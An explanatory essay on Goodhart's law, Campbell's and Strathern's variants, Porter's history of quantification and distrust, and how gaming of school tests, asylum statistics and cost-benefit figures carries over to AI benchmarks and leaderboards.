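# Why benchmarks become targets when trust is low: Goodhart's law, Porter's history of quantification and the gaming of AI tests

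## What does it mean for a measure to become a target?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it to control, reward or punish. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed the effect in monetary policy in the 1970s. Social scientists have described similar problems with crime statistics, factory quotas, school tests and university ratings. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now have the same worry about the public tests that developers use to compare their systems.

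Suppose parents and officials want to know how much mathematics a school's pupils have learned. This learning is a construct, a quality they want to know about but cannot observe directly. So they set a test and use the score as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. As long as the result has no consequences, the score is only information. Then the education ministry announces that schools with rising scores will get more money and that heads of schools with falling scores will lose their jobs. The school now has stakes in the test, meaning what it gains or loses by its score. The score has become a target, a measure on which rewards, penalties or reputation depend.

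A test is an imperfect proxy even before it becomes a target. The Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz gave two reasons in *Measuring Up* (2008). Some goals of schooling, such as the motivation to learn, are poorly suited to large-scale testing, and even in subjects that are well suited to it, a test covers only a very small sample of a large body of knowledge. Koretz imagined a magazine editor choosing interns by vocabulary. A typical adolescent knows too many words to test them all, so the editor picks 40, none so rare that everybody fails and none so common that everybody passes. The 40 words work reasonably well because applicants who know more of them tend to know more words in general.

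Then somebody teaches every applicant the 40 words on the way in. Most now score high, and the ranking mainly reflects who paid attention to the lesson. The applicants do know the 40 words, but this no longer indicates whether they know the thousands that the editor never asked about. Koretz calls the result score inflation, the part of a rise in scores that no improvement in the construct explains. Gaming is the conduct that produces it, raising a score without a matching improvement in the construct, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

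### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s many central banks chose the quantity of money as a means of controlling inflation. Measures of it ranged from narrow ones, which covered little more than cash and current accounts, to broad ones, which also included deposits that earn interest. Each central bank picked the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate such a relation for Britain in 1970, and it looked stable.

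The relation broke down within a couple of years. The authorities had lifted their direct limits on bank lending in 1971, and banks began to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Rates were at times high enough that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back, which raised the broad count of money without a matching rise in incomes. The narrow count behaved much as before. Some breakdown was to be expected, because these years included an oil shock and a property boom, and because a relation chosen for its good past fit usually owes part of that fit to luck. But Goodhart was struck that, in most countries, the relation failed worst for whichever count the central bank had chosen.

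At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was half joking, and in an encyclopedia entry that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, gives somewhat better support. It reports a comparison of developed economies in which the measure each country targeted behaved differently from the ones it didn't.

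The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart holds that his law contains the core of this "Lucas critique" but is a little broader, because authorities that announce a target also want to report success and may ignore manipulation they notice.

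Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, published two "pessimistic laws" in 1976. He wrote that the more a number is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

His example from policing shows how the two differ. Officials judged some American police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record a complaint, or by recording it only once they had solved the case, and either practice made the statistic misleading. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the better his deal. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions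 were false. When they were, the harm went beyond the statistic, because the court sentenced the burglar too lightly and the police closed cases whose real culprits were still free.

Goodhart and Campbell were making different claims. Goodhart's regularity is a relation between two quantities, and it can collapse even when both are measured accurately. In 1973 the count of broad money was accurate, but it had stopped moving with income. Campbell was concerned with numbers that people falsify or distort, and also with harm to the work the numbers describe, which Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover. Applied to the school, Goodhart's claim is that scores will no longer track learning, and Campbell adds that the teaching may get worse as well. Campbell made exactly this charge against achievement tests, though he admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

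The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the spread of auditing in British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's law to the study of accountability the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everybody expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one graduate from another, even if nobody cheats.

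Strathern's wording is the easiest of the three to remember, but it leaves out the qualifications in the other two. Goodhart wrote "tend to", and Campbell made the corruption a matter of degree. Taken literally, Strathern's version would make the school's test scores worthless on the day the ministry attached money to them. Koretz, who has spent decades documenting score inflation, would still keep standardised tests in any system for monitoring schools, provided that the system sharply reduces bad test preparation (*Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability*, 2017). The law's name is also now used more broadly. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply it to a whole class of failures in which pushing a metric further becomes useless or harmful, and they distinguish several mechanisms behind them. A safer reading of the law is that stakes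 give people a reason to break the connection between proxy and construct, and that how far it breaks depends on what they are able to do.

### Ways to raise a score

The head of the school has to raise the mathematics score. She can first try to get the pupils to learn more mathematics. Her teachers might find better methods or teach for more hours, and everyone might work harder. Up to a point, this produces the real gains the ministry was hoping for, which would also appear on other mathematics tests and outside school.

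She can also shift effort towards what the test covers. Koretz calls this reallocation, and it is often sensible: if pupils do badly on basic equations, they should spend more time on them. It inflates scores when the time comes from important topics that the test leaves out. Suppose a syllabus has ten equally important topics, the test covers six, and pupils have mastered 60% of each. Teachers move hours from the four untested topics to the six tested ones, and mastery of the tested topics rises to 80% while mastery of the others falls to 50%. The score rises by 20 points, but mastery of the whole syllabus rises by only 8, from 60% to 68%, so the other 12 points are inflation. If mastery of the untested topics had fallen to 30%, the whole rise would have been inflation. Koretz thinks "alignment", the matching of lessons and tests to published standards, is reallocation under another name,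 because an aligned test is still a small sample of the syllabus. Many officials nonetheless regard it as a protection against inflation.

Teachers can also coach pupils on the format of the test. For example, they can train pupils to answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating the wrong options, a skill of little use when there is no list of options to choose from. Coached pupils may know the tested material less well than their scores indicate, whereas pupils who have only had their hours reallocated do know it that well. A little coaching does no harm and can make scores more accurate, as when young children learn how to fill in a machine-read answer sheet before their first test. But according to *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, the design features that make modern tests reliable measures of pupils also make coaching worthwhile for teachers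 once officials use the results to judge them.

People can also game a measure by choosing who or what to count. The Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, lists in *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* the manipulation of which pupils sit the test and the favouring of "bubble students", those close to a threshold that matters for the school's rating. If the ministry counts passes, an hour with a pupil who is one mark short is more likely to add a pass than an hour with a pupil who is twenty short. Campbell knew of a similar case in an employment office where managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. A school's average can also rise without any pupil scoring higher than before if some of the weakest stay at home on the day of the test.

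Finally, the head or her staff can falsify results by changing answers or inventing scores.

Of these, only falsification is inherently dishonest. A teacher who drops geometry to make room for algebra is responding to an incentive that the ministry created, and may well do so openly, believing that it helps. Whether selection and coaching are innocent or devious depends on the rules and on what people conceal. In *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, the Oxford researchers Hood and Piotrowska reserve the word "gaming" for this middle ground, which they compare to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. Their classic case is a 1950s Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that meets a production target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The nail is real and breaks no rule, but it is plainly not what the planners wanted. The wider sense of gaming, which includes falsification,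 has a practical advantage for people interpreting a score, because they can ask whether it misleads without first settling anybody's motives.

People disagree about what counts as gaming a measure. In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors were found to have taught the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the defence has a certain logic, since it treats the proxy as if it were the construct.

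Every response on the list except real improvement can inflate a score, each in a different way. After reallocation, the tested topics no longer represent the subject, and after coaching, the answers no longer reflect skill at those topics. With selection, the test-takers do not represent the school, and with falsification, the record does not match the answers. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened, if any. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, therefore considered the traditional ways of validating a test inadequate for judging gains under high stakes. A test may measure pupils well in an ordinary year and still mislead about how much they have improved since the ministry began to pay for improvement.

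People inside the system can't be counted on to find out either. In American school districts, Koretz observes, everyone from the teacher's aide to the state superintendent has the same incentive to raise scores, and nobody has a strong incentive to worry about how they rise. When the target is higher than they can reach through better teaching, they must choose between failing and cutting corners.

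### From tests to benchmarks

The same terms apply to AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or by users' votes. The construct might be a model's ability to write software, and the proxy the share of programming tasks it completes. During the test the model runs inside a harness, the software that sets its instructions, tools and memory, so a developer can sometimes raise a score by improving the harness without changing the model. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a model usually means adjusting it until some number improves. In AI, unlike in schools, a measure is therefore the target from the start, before any developer has a reputation to protect.

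Campbell compared two counts in Chicago, the vote and the census. Elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. One city is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests looking at what people use a number for before looking at how carefully they collect it.

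A measure can acquire that kind of weight for mundane reasons. A common test allows comparisons between schools that teachers' own grades do not, and, as Koretz remarks, buying a test and setting a target is vastly cheaper than helping teachers to teach better. A government may also want to look firm and credible, which is how Goodhart explains the numerical targets for broad money published under Margaret Thatcher. Economists at the Bank of England, including Goodhart, had warned that the relation between broad money and national income was too unreliable to support such targets, but by his account ministers went ahead without caveats. In the summer of 1980 broad money grew by nearly 5% in a single month, more than double the Bank's forecast.

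If a government needs a number in order to be believed, the people who must accept its decisions do not trust its judgement alone. The historian Theodore Porter has argued that public numbers usually get their authority from this lack of trust. If he is right, the most influential measures will be found where trust is lowest. It is not yet clear whether AI benchmarks are an example, or whether convenience is enough to explain their influence.

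## Why do institutions turn to numbers when they are not trusted?

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argued that officials and experts often took up strict numerical methods because outsiders suspected them of bias and they lacked the standing to insist on their own judgement. He thought the common explanation for the spread of numbers in public life, that they worked so well in physics that other fields copied them, left out a good deal. Wise, Morgan and colleagues, in *Ted's Numbers*, a collection of essays for his retirement, call Porter's thesis "thoroughly counterintuitive" because it traces the appeal of numbers to the weakness of state bureaucracies and not to their strength.

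Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide" (quoted in Passi and Jackson's *Trust in Data Science*, 2018). Suppose an official must decide which of two towns gets a dam. If she says that in her experience the first site is better, people in the other town will ask whether she is favoring her friends. If a published formula gives the first site a higher score, she can reply that anybody who applied the formula would have reached the same result.

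Porter calls authority of this kind mechanical objectivity. People gain it by following fixed, impersonal rules instead of using discretion. Everyday speech often treats "objective" as another word for "true", but Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, sets that meaning aside and uses the word as the opposite of "subjective". A result is objective in this sense if it does not depend on who worked it out, and it can still be wrong. (The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the same term for something narrower, the preference of nineteenth-century scientists for photographs and other images that a machine makes without their judgement.)

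His clearest example is income tax. Nobody believes that the tax code works out each citizen's just contribution. Wise experts, free to decide what each household owes, might do better, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. If the government asked citizens to pay what they thought was fair, they would dwell on their hardships and pay too little. So everyone puts up with a long and tedious set of rules.

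Such rules matter most among strangers. After years of watching lessons, the head of a school may know who her best teachers are. A ministry official in the capital has never seen those lessons and cannot tell whether she is being insightful or showing favouritism, but he can read a table of test scores. This is why Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance". The table contains far less than the head knows, and it mostly leaves out things the official would have had to take on trust.

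### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's most detailed case is the early history of cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's total expected benefits and costs in money. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and waterways, worked out much of the method before the economists now associated with it. Early in the twentieth century, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter's chapter on the subject, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise its methods. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps didn't look closely either, because they hoped for projects in their own districts.

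Under the Flood Control Act of 1936, a new flood-control project could go ahead only if the Army Corps of Engineers found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Similar requirements for navigation and irrigation followed within a few years. The Corps did not change its habits immediately. But Congress was now paying for much more construction, which gave more people a reason to object, and the law let them do so by arguing that a project's costs outweighed its benefits.

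Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as government interference in their business. Their representatives told congressional hearings that the US Army Corps of Engineers had exaggerated the value of this power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways, which competed with waterways for freight, wanted to know how the Corps had predicted traffic and calculated the savings to shippers, and which interest rate it had assumed. The companies seldom won, but Porter argues that their hostile questions made it very hard for the Corps to keep defending its own discretion, so it had to spell out its methods.

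Fights inside the government did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said the choice of agency should depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through flood control, the Corps's business, or through irrigation, the Bureau's. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. Farmers with small and large holdings pressed for the figures that suited them. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

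The agencies tried to end such feuds by negotiating common methods. When negotiation failed, they looked for principles that did not belong to any one agency, and increasingly hired academic economists to supply and apply those principles. The Bureau of the Budget, which answered to the president, supervised the work, and later the courts did too. A collection of office habits became a branch of economics.

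This is better evidence for Porter's thesis than a comparison between countries would be, because the organisation and its work stayed much the same while the opposition grew. However, *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (National Research Council, 2004) dates the Corps's first standard economic procedures to the 1920s, when its budgets were already growing but its critics were not yet so troublesome. An agency with hundreds of projects needs routines even if everybody trusts it. The Corps may therefore have begun to standardise because it was large, and ended up with rules it could not easily set aside because it was distrusted.

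Even then, much remained negotiable. A dam costs money now and brings benefits for decades, so somebody has to choose a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that people must wait for it. For example, a dam that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $6 million a year for 50 years passes easily at a rate of 3%, because those benefits are worth about $154 million today. At 7% they are worth about $83 million and the dam fails, even though the forecasts about water, crops and floods are the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) explains that some projects that Congress had authorised faced uncertain funding because they fell short at the 7% rate that the executive branch used.

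The Corps' figures gave evidence of fairness, but, as The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* points out, they also helped it justify rejecting projects it did not want to build. Better methods did not always settle disputes, either. The Cato Institute describes the Chehalis river basin in Washington state, where people have argued about flood control for over a century and cost-benefit analysis has, if anything, added to the deadlock.

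### Experts who kept their discretion

If distrust leads to fixed rules, experts who are trusted more should be able to avoid them. Porter tested this idea on several professions, starting with two that calculate for a living.

In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures are often misleading unless an expert interprets them. A legal balance sheet can make a nearly bankrupt firm look healthy, and an auditor who knew this could help investors greatly by telling them. Government regulators preferred standard categories that left no room for opinion because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in published accounts. The accountants largely lost, and they had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything to them.

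British actuaries, who work out how much money an insurer needs to keep its promises, successfully resisted a similar demand in the nineteenth century. Insurance scandals had appeared in Charles Dickens's novels, and the government wanted standard accounts for insurance firms. Jerome Ravetz recounts in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), his review of Porter's book for Issues in Science and Technology, that the actuaries and accountants told the public to rely on their skill and judgement. They added that too much openness would cause needless alarm, and that informal, private understandings would be enough.

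The actuaries had a sound technical argument against a fixed formula. An insurer's promises fall due over decades, so their cost today depends on guesses about interest rates and how long a particular group of customers will live, and a formula that suits one company can be wrong for another. The actuaries also had an interest in avoiding a fixed formula, because it would have allowed outsiders to check their work. The American accountants had a sound technical argument and the same interest. Porter argues that the results differed because the Americans were the weaker profession, more exposed to courts and regulators who would not defer to them.

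French state engineers are harder to fit into the thesis. They had high status and secure positions, but they still calculated a great deal. Most had trained at the École Polytechnique, an elite school founded in 1794, which gave them a unity and a collective identity, according to Belhoste and Chatzis's *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*. In 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out how to value a bridge by asking how much each user would pay rather than go without it, instead of counting the tolls. An essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences dates the theory of cost-benefit analysis at least to this work, some 90 years before the US government officially adopted the method for water projects.

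So weakness can't be what makes experts calculate. But the French engineers did come under pressure to turn their judgement into rules that anyone could apply, and they resisted it successfully. Porter's explanation, as Rob Hagendijk summarises it in a 1999 review, is that they were a professional elite at the heart of a centralised state. A narrower version of Porter's thesis still holds. Experts calculate for many reasons, including to help them decide, but they give up the right to overrule the calculation mainly when they are too weak to keep it.

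Even this version can become circular. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and he also treats the accountants' deference to routine as a sign that they were not an elite. If discretion defines an elite, then experts outside it have to follow rules by definition. The claim has content only if there is other evidence of weakness, as there is in the best cases. The French engineers' schooling and posts show their strength regardless of how they used their calculations, and the questions from railway companies show how exposed the Corps was before it codified anything.

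Porter's last case is high-energy physics, one of the most mathematical sciences. According to Ravetz, its leading researchers rely on detailed knowledge of one another, including whose results usually hold up, and treat refereed publication and standard quantitative techniques as secondary. They measure constantly, but they don't use a fixed rule to decide whom to believe. In *Science Without Trust*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2025) disputes the common view that scientists must trust each other to communicate and cooperate. If he is right, the physicists may depend less on trust than Porter supposed, although a small group can still check on its members in ways that would not work among thousands of strangers.

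Psychologists were in a very different position, and many came to rely on significance tests, which let a researcher count a result as a finding only if chance alone would produce it less often than a threshold set in advance. Within psychology, Porter found, the early adopters of these strict methods were educational psychologists and parapsychologists, who study alleged powers such as telepathy and whose claims were so suspect that they needed every sign of objectivity they could get. One edition of the American psychologists' publication manual told researchers to treat the result of a significance test like an income tax return, taking what was due to them and no more. In medicine, the tests spread largely through trials of new treatments, because regulators wanted a way to judge drug companies' products without seeming arbitrary.

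### From adopting a number to gaming it

*Trust in Numbers* explains why an official whom people distrust would tie her decisions to a rule, but none of this history shows that people go on to game the numbers they adopt. The explanation could be correct even if the rule worked exactly as intended. To connect distrust to Goodhart's law, we also need to know what people do once money or reputation depends on the result, which Porter took up in later work on mental asylums.

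*Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) begins with the madness of King George III. In January 1789 a House of Commons committee questioned Richard Warren, one of the king's physicians, about Francis Willis, an outsider the court had brought in to treat the king. Willis's reputation rested on the claim that he had cured nine patients in ten for 27 years. The committee asked Warren whether he would want evidence for this besides Willis's own word, and he said he certainly would.

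In the following century, asylums produced large amounts of such evidence. Every year they published tables of the patients they had admitted, cured, improved or lost. Officials, donors and legislators used the tables to compare institutions and decide what to fund, so the cure rate became a target. In the United States, reported cure rates for recent cases rose to 90%, the same figure that had sounded like boasting when Willis claimed it.

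Pliny Earle, who ran an asylum in Northampton, Massachusetts, explained in 1877 how his predecessors had arrived at high cure rates. Samuel Woodward, the first superintendent of the Worcester asylum, had calculated cures as a share of the patients who left, without counting those who died there. If an asylum took in 100 patients, of whom 45 recovered, 5 left uncured, 20 died and 30 remained, Woodward's method would give a cure rate of 45 out of 50, or 90%, although only 45% of the people who came in had recovered. Earle also found that hardly any asylum corrected its figures for relapses, and admitted that he had not done so himself in an earlier post. One of his own patients had entered 59 times in 29 years and left as "recovered" 46 times.

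A poorhouse that sent a dying inmate to an asylum could report a discharge, while the asylum would have to report the death. In response, asylum directors proposed not counting patients who arrived extremely ill and died within weeks.

By the end of the century, cure rates at some of the largest asylums were below 20%. Gaming in the early years explains only part of this fall. Judges were also sending the asylums people whom nobody could help, some after years in a prison or a barn. Directors also had an honest reason to report recent cases separately, since they believed that treatment worked only if it came early. The true rate was unknowable because asylums did not agree on what counted as a cure. French officials led an effort in the late 1860s to standardise the categories across countries, but it failed, partly because of the Franco-Prussian War.

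Porter uses the term "thin prescription" for judging a person or an institution by a few numbers, or ideally by one. A fixed rule is useful because without one, an experimenter whose treatment has failed can always find excuses, such as claiming that patients who lost their jobs during the trial should not count. But once a calculation replaces opinion in making a decision, people who would have argued about the decision have a reason to fight over the number instead.

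The people being measured are also well placed to game the numbers. A central office often delegates work because the people doing it know things the office does not. They also know how the figures are produced, and therefore how to improve them without improving the work. The office could try to prevent this by specifying every detail, but it would then lose the benefit of their knowledge. An outsider asks for a number because she cannot judge the work herself, so she is also unlikely to notice when the number stops reflecting the work. This is the strongest link between Porter's thesis and Goodhart's law.

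Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, came to a similar view in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local councils, as part of the same movement that prompted Strathern's article. Auditors who spend a few days in a hospital can't repeat the doctors' work, so they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring its own quality and whether the paperwork is in order. This gives the hospital a reason to produce good paperwork.

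Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In what he called decoupling, an organisation sets up an office to satisfy the auditors while everybody else carries on as before, so the audit reveals little about the work. In colonisation, staff come to organise the work itself around what auditors can check. This is close to Campbell's warning that using a number to monitor an activity can corrupt the activity. Power also doubted that auditing removes the need for trust. People who do not trust a hospital end up trusting its auditors instead, and they usually know even less about auditing than about medicine.

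Porter and Power show how gaming can follow from distrust, and Porter's account of asylums is a convincing example. But neither measured how common gaming is or how much it distorts a typical figure. Porter's discussion of modern banks and American school tests is mostly polemical, and the careful evidence on schools and hospitals comes from other researchers.

### Objections to Porter's account

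*Trust in Numbers* won a prize and drew more than 40 reviews within a few years. Hagendijk reports that many of the reviewers liked it and some despised it. The book can be criticized for relying on a handful of cases that Porter chose himself. He included both experts who escaped fixed rules and experts who did not, which is better than choosing only one kind. But the British actuaries and American accountants worked in different centuries and under different laws, and any of these differences might explain why only the actuaries kept their discretion. Nobody has listed professions, rated their standing in advance and counted how many of the weak ones lost their discretion. Porter's cases show that distrust can produce rigid rules, and the Corps's case shows how, but they can't show how often this happens.

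Strong states use numbers too. The sociologist Martha Lampland has studied the management of farm work in Hungary, where Stalinist officials set out to modernise the economy and society, according to Global Integrity's summary of her research. A one-party dictatorship did not need to reassure hostile outsiders such as railway companies. Porter acknowledged in an interview about data collection that counting requires power (Florin and Porter, in *The Greatest Number*). Standard tests in American schools strengthened principals at the expense of teachers, and drug trials strengthened regulators at the expense of doctors.

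Numbers are still linked to distrust in these examples, but the direction is different. The Corps adopted numbers to defend itself against suspicious outsiders. A ministry that sets targets for schools is the suspicious outsider, and it imposes numbers on people whose judgement it doubts. In both cases, someone refuses to accept an expert's unaided judgement, and the expert is too weak to insist on it. But an institution that publishes a number isn't necessarily weak.

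Numbers may also spread because they work. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies that compared trained clinicians with simple statistical formulas at tasks such as predicting which patients would recover or which prisoners would offend again. In almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. If that is typical, an institution could sensibly prefer the formula even when everybody trusts its experts. Porter accepts that psychologists and sociologists had good scientific reasons to use statistics, since they study populations. In his view, though, these reasons don't explain the insistence on one almost mechanical procedure for every problem.

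Meehl's findings also offer Porter some support, because many clinicians went on relying on their own judgement for decades after he published them. Evidence of accuracy was not enough to make a secure profession give up its discretion. Experts may well adopt a number both because it is useful and because outsiders distrust them. The way to separate these reasons, for AI benchmarks as well, is to find out whether outsiders were demanding proof when the experts adopted the number.

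Porter doesn't recommend reading this history as a story of loss, in which wise professionals give way to bureaucrats with formulas. In his conversation with Florin, he warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few individuals decide who is in need. Even without ill will, they may respond most to suffering close to them, and people who seem different will do badly. A rule that forbids exceptions protects those people. He thinks officials can temper rules with professional discretion, but that a public authority will find it hard to balance the two.

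Numbers often replaced trust that was based on rank. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play thought in 1885 that countries with a hereditary aristocracy had little need of statistics, because aristocrats had learned from childhood how to govern. Victorian actuaries defended the British way of regulating, which Ravetz calls closed and paternalistic. He sees its weakness in the "mad cow" epidemic of the 1980s and 1990s, when a complacent government failed even to set up a database of affected herds. Public numbers became prominent partly because people hoped they would control corruption, and Porter thinks it rash to assume that they have failed. Anyone who objects to a gamed number therefore has to compare it with the judgement it replaced, including the favouritism and mistakes that outsiders could not see.

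## Why does relying on a number make it less reliable?

The asylum directors raised their cure rates by choosing which patients to count. But a number can mislead people even when nobody has manipulated it, because they use it to choose between options.

Suppose a university ranks applicants by a test. Each score is the sum of an applicant's quality, which the university wants to know, and noise, such as luck with the questions or a bad night's sleep. Quality and noise both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance, or spread. One applicant scores 2 points above average. She could be 2 points better than average with ordinary luck, or an average applicant with 2 points of good luck. A combination of higher quality and good luck is more likely than either alone, and the best estimate is that she is 1 point better than average.

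When an applicant scores above average, the share of that lead that reflects quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, that share is 80%, so an applicant who scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better than the average applicant.

The test is as accurate as it ever was. Good and bad luck cancel out across all the applicants, but not among those the university admits, because some of them got in because they were lucky.

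This bias grows with the number of candidates. If a developer privately tested 27 equally good versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published only the best score, luck alone would put that score, on average, about 2 standard deviations of noise above the mean of the 27. This would happen even if each score were an honest measurement. The gain grows slowly after that, reaching about 3.2 standard deviations with 1,000 versions.

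Picking the highest scorer still helps when the entries differ in quality. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among 27 entries will score about 2.8 points above the mean, but its true quality will exceed the mean by only half as much, about 1.4 points.

In this example, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however extreme the score, because the noise is normally distributed and huge errors are therefore extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the case where very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality. The relation can then reverse at the top, so that among the highest scorers a higher score goes with lower quality. An entry that only just reaches the top group probably needed some quality to get there. One that is far ahead of the rest is likely to be of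 ordinary quality, because it probably got there through a freak error, such as a bug in the marking software that gives full marks to a blank answer.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call selection for luck "regressional", the first of their four variants of Goodhart's law, and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players.

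People who know how noisy a score is can discount high scores accordingly. This gives them realistic expectations, but doesn't change the ranking if every score is equally noisy. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that such noise is ordinary statistical error and irrelevant to a law about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is partly right, since nobody's behaviour has changed. But this kind of luck was part of Goodhart's original case, because each central bank had picked the measure of money that best fitted past data.

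In the extremal variant, selecting on the proxy leads people into a range where its old relation to the construct no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Anyone who learned the relation between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. The same thing happens when people fit a simple rule to typical cases and use it to look for exceptional ones.

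In the causal variant, somebody acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and so changes the proxy's relation to the goal. If an energy company builds enough windmills where past wind readings were highest, they will slow the wind there, even if the readings were perfectly accurate. A teacher who falsifies grades is a simpler case.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story they treat as possibly legendary, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. The breeders had a reason to look for whatever the officials had failed to specify, so the error they introduced was not random.

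The four variants often occur together. The adversarial one overlaps with the rest by definition, since a second party can cause any of the others. A school that coaches pupils on a test's format exploits a causal failure, and a developer that publishes the best of 27 results exploits a regressional one. Most of the gaming in schools, police departments and asylums was adversarial in this sense, although few of the people involved meant any harm.

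### Work that nobody measures

A proxy can also damage the thing it stands for even when it is perfectly accurate about what it covers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), starts with the puzzle of why most employees receive a fixed wage even where good measures of their output exist. Standard theory at the time implied that employers should tie pay to results whenever they could measure them, with some allowance for the risk this puts on workers.

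Their explanation is that most jobs contain several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them. A factory worker may have to produce many items, make them well and look after the machine. If the factory pays by the item, the worker has a reason to hurry and to neglect the machine. In their main model, all tasks draw on the same supply of attention, so when one task is rewarded, the worker gives up more by attending to any other. A worker who spends an hour oiling the machine loses an hour of piece-rate pay.

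The employer cannot pay for maintenance and quality without measuring them, so the remaining way to restore the balance is to pay less for quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, however accurately the employer can count the output.

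Their main example was an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression, which the tests didn't cover. Under the model, the opponents are right if the neglected goals matter enough and teachers would work reasonably hard on a fixed salary. If teachers would otherwise do very little, the bonus may be worth its cost. The case against the bonus is also weaker when one activity helps another, for example when pupils who write more essays also do better on the reading test.

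Employers can also reorganise the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and put the rest into another with weak ones. One teacher might drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a fixed salary taught essay writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this could explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter by the month.

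*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, applies similar reasoning to AI benchmarks. It models a game in which an evaluator announces how it will test models and a developer then decides what to train. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The paper proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society, because it gives the developer no reason to work on anything else. This holds even if no test questions leak into the training data. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything that might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. This advantage shrinks as the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to test.

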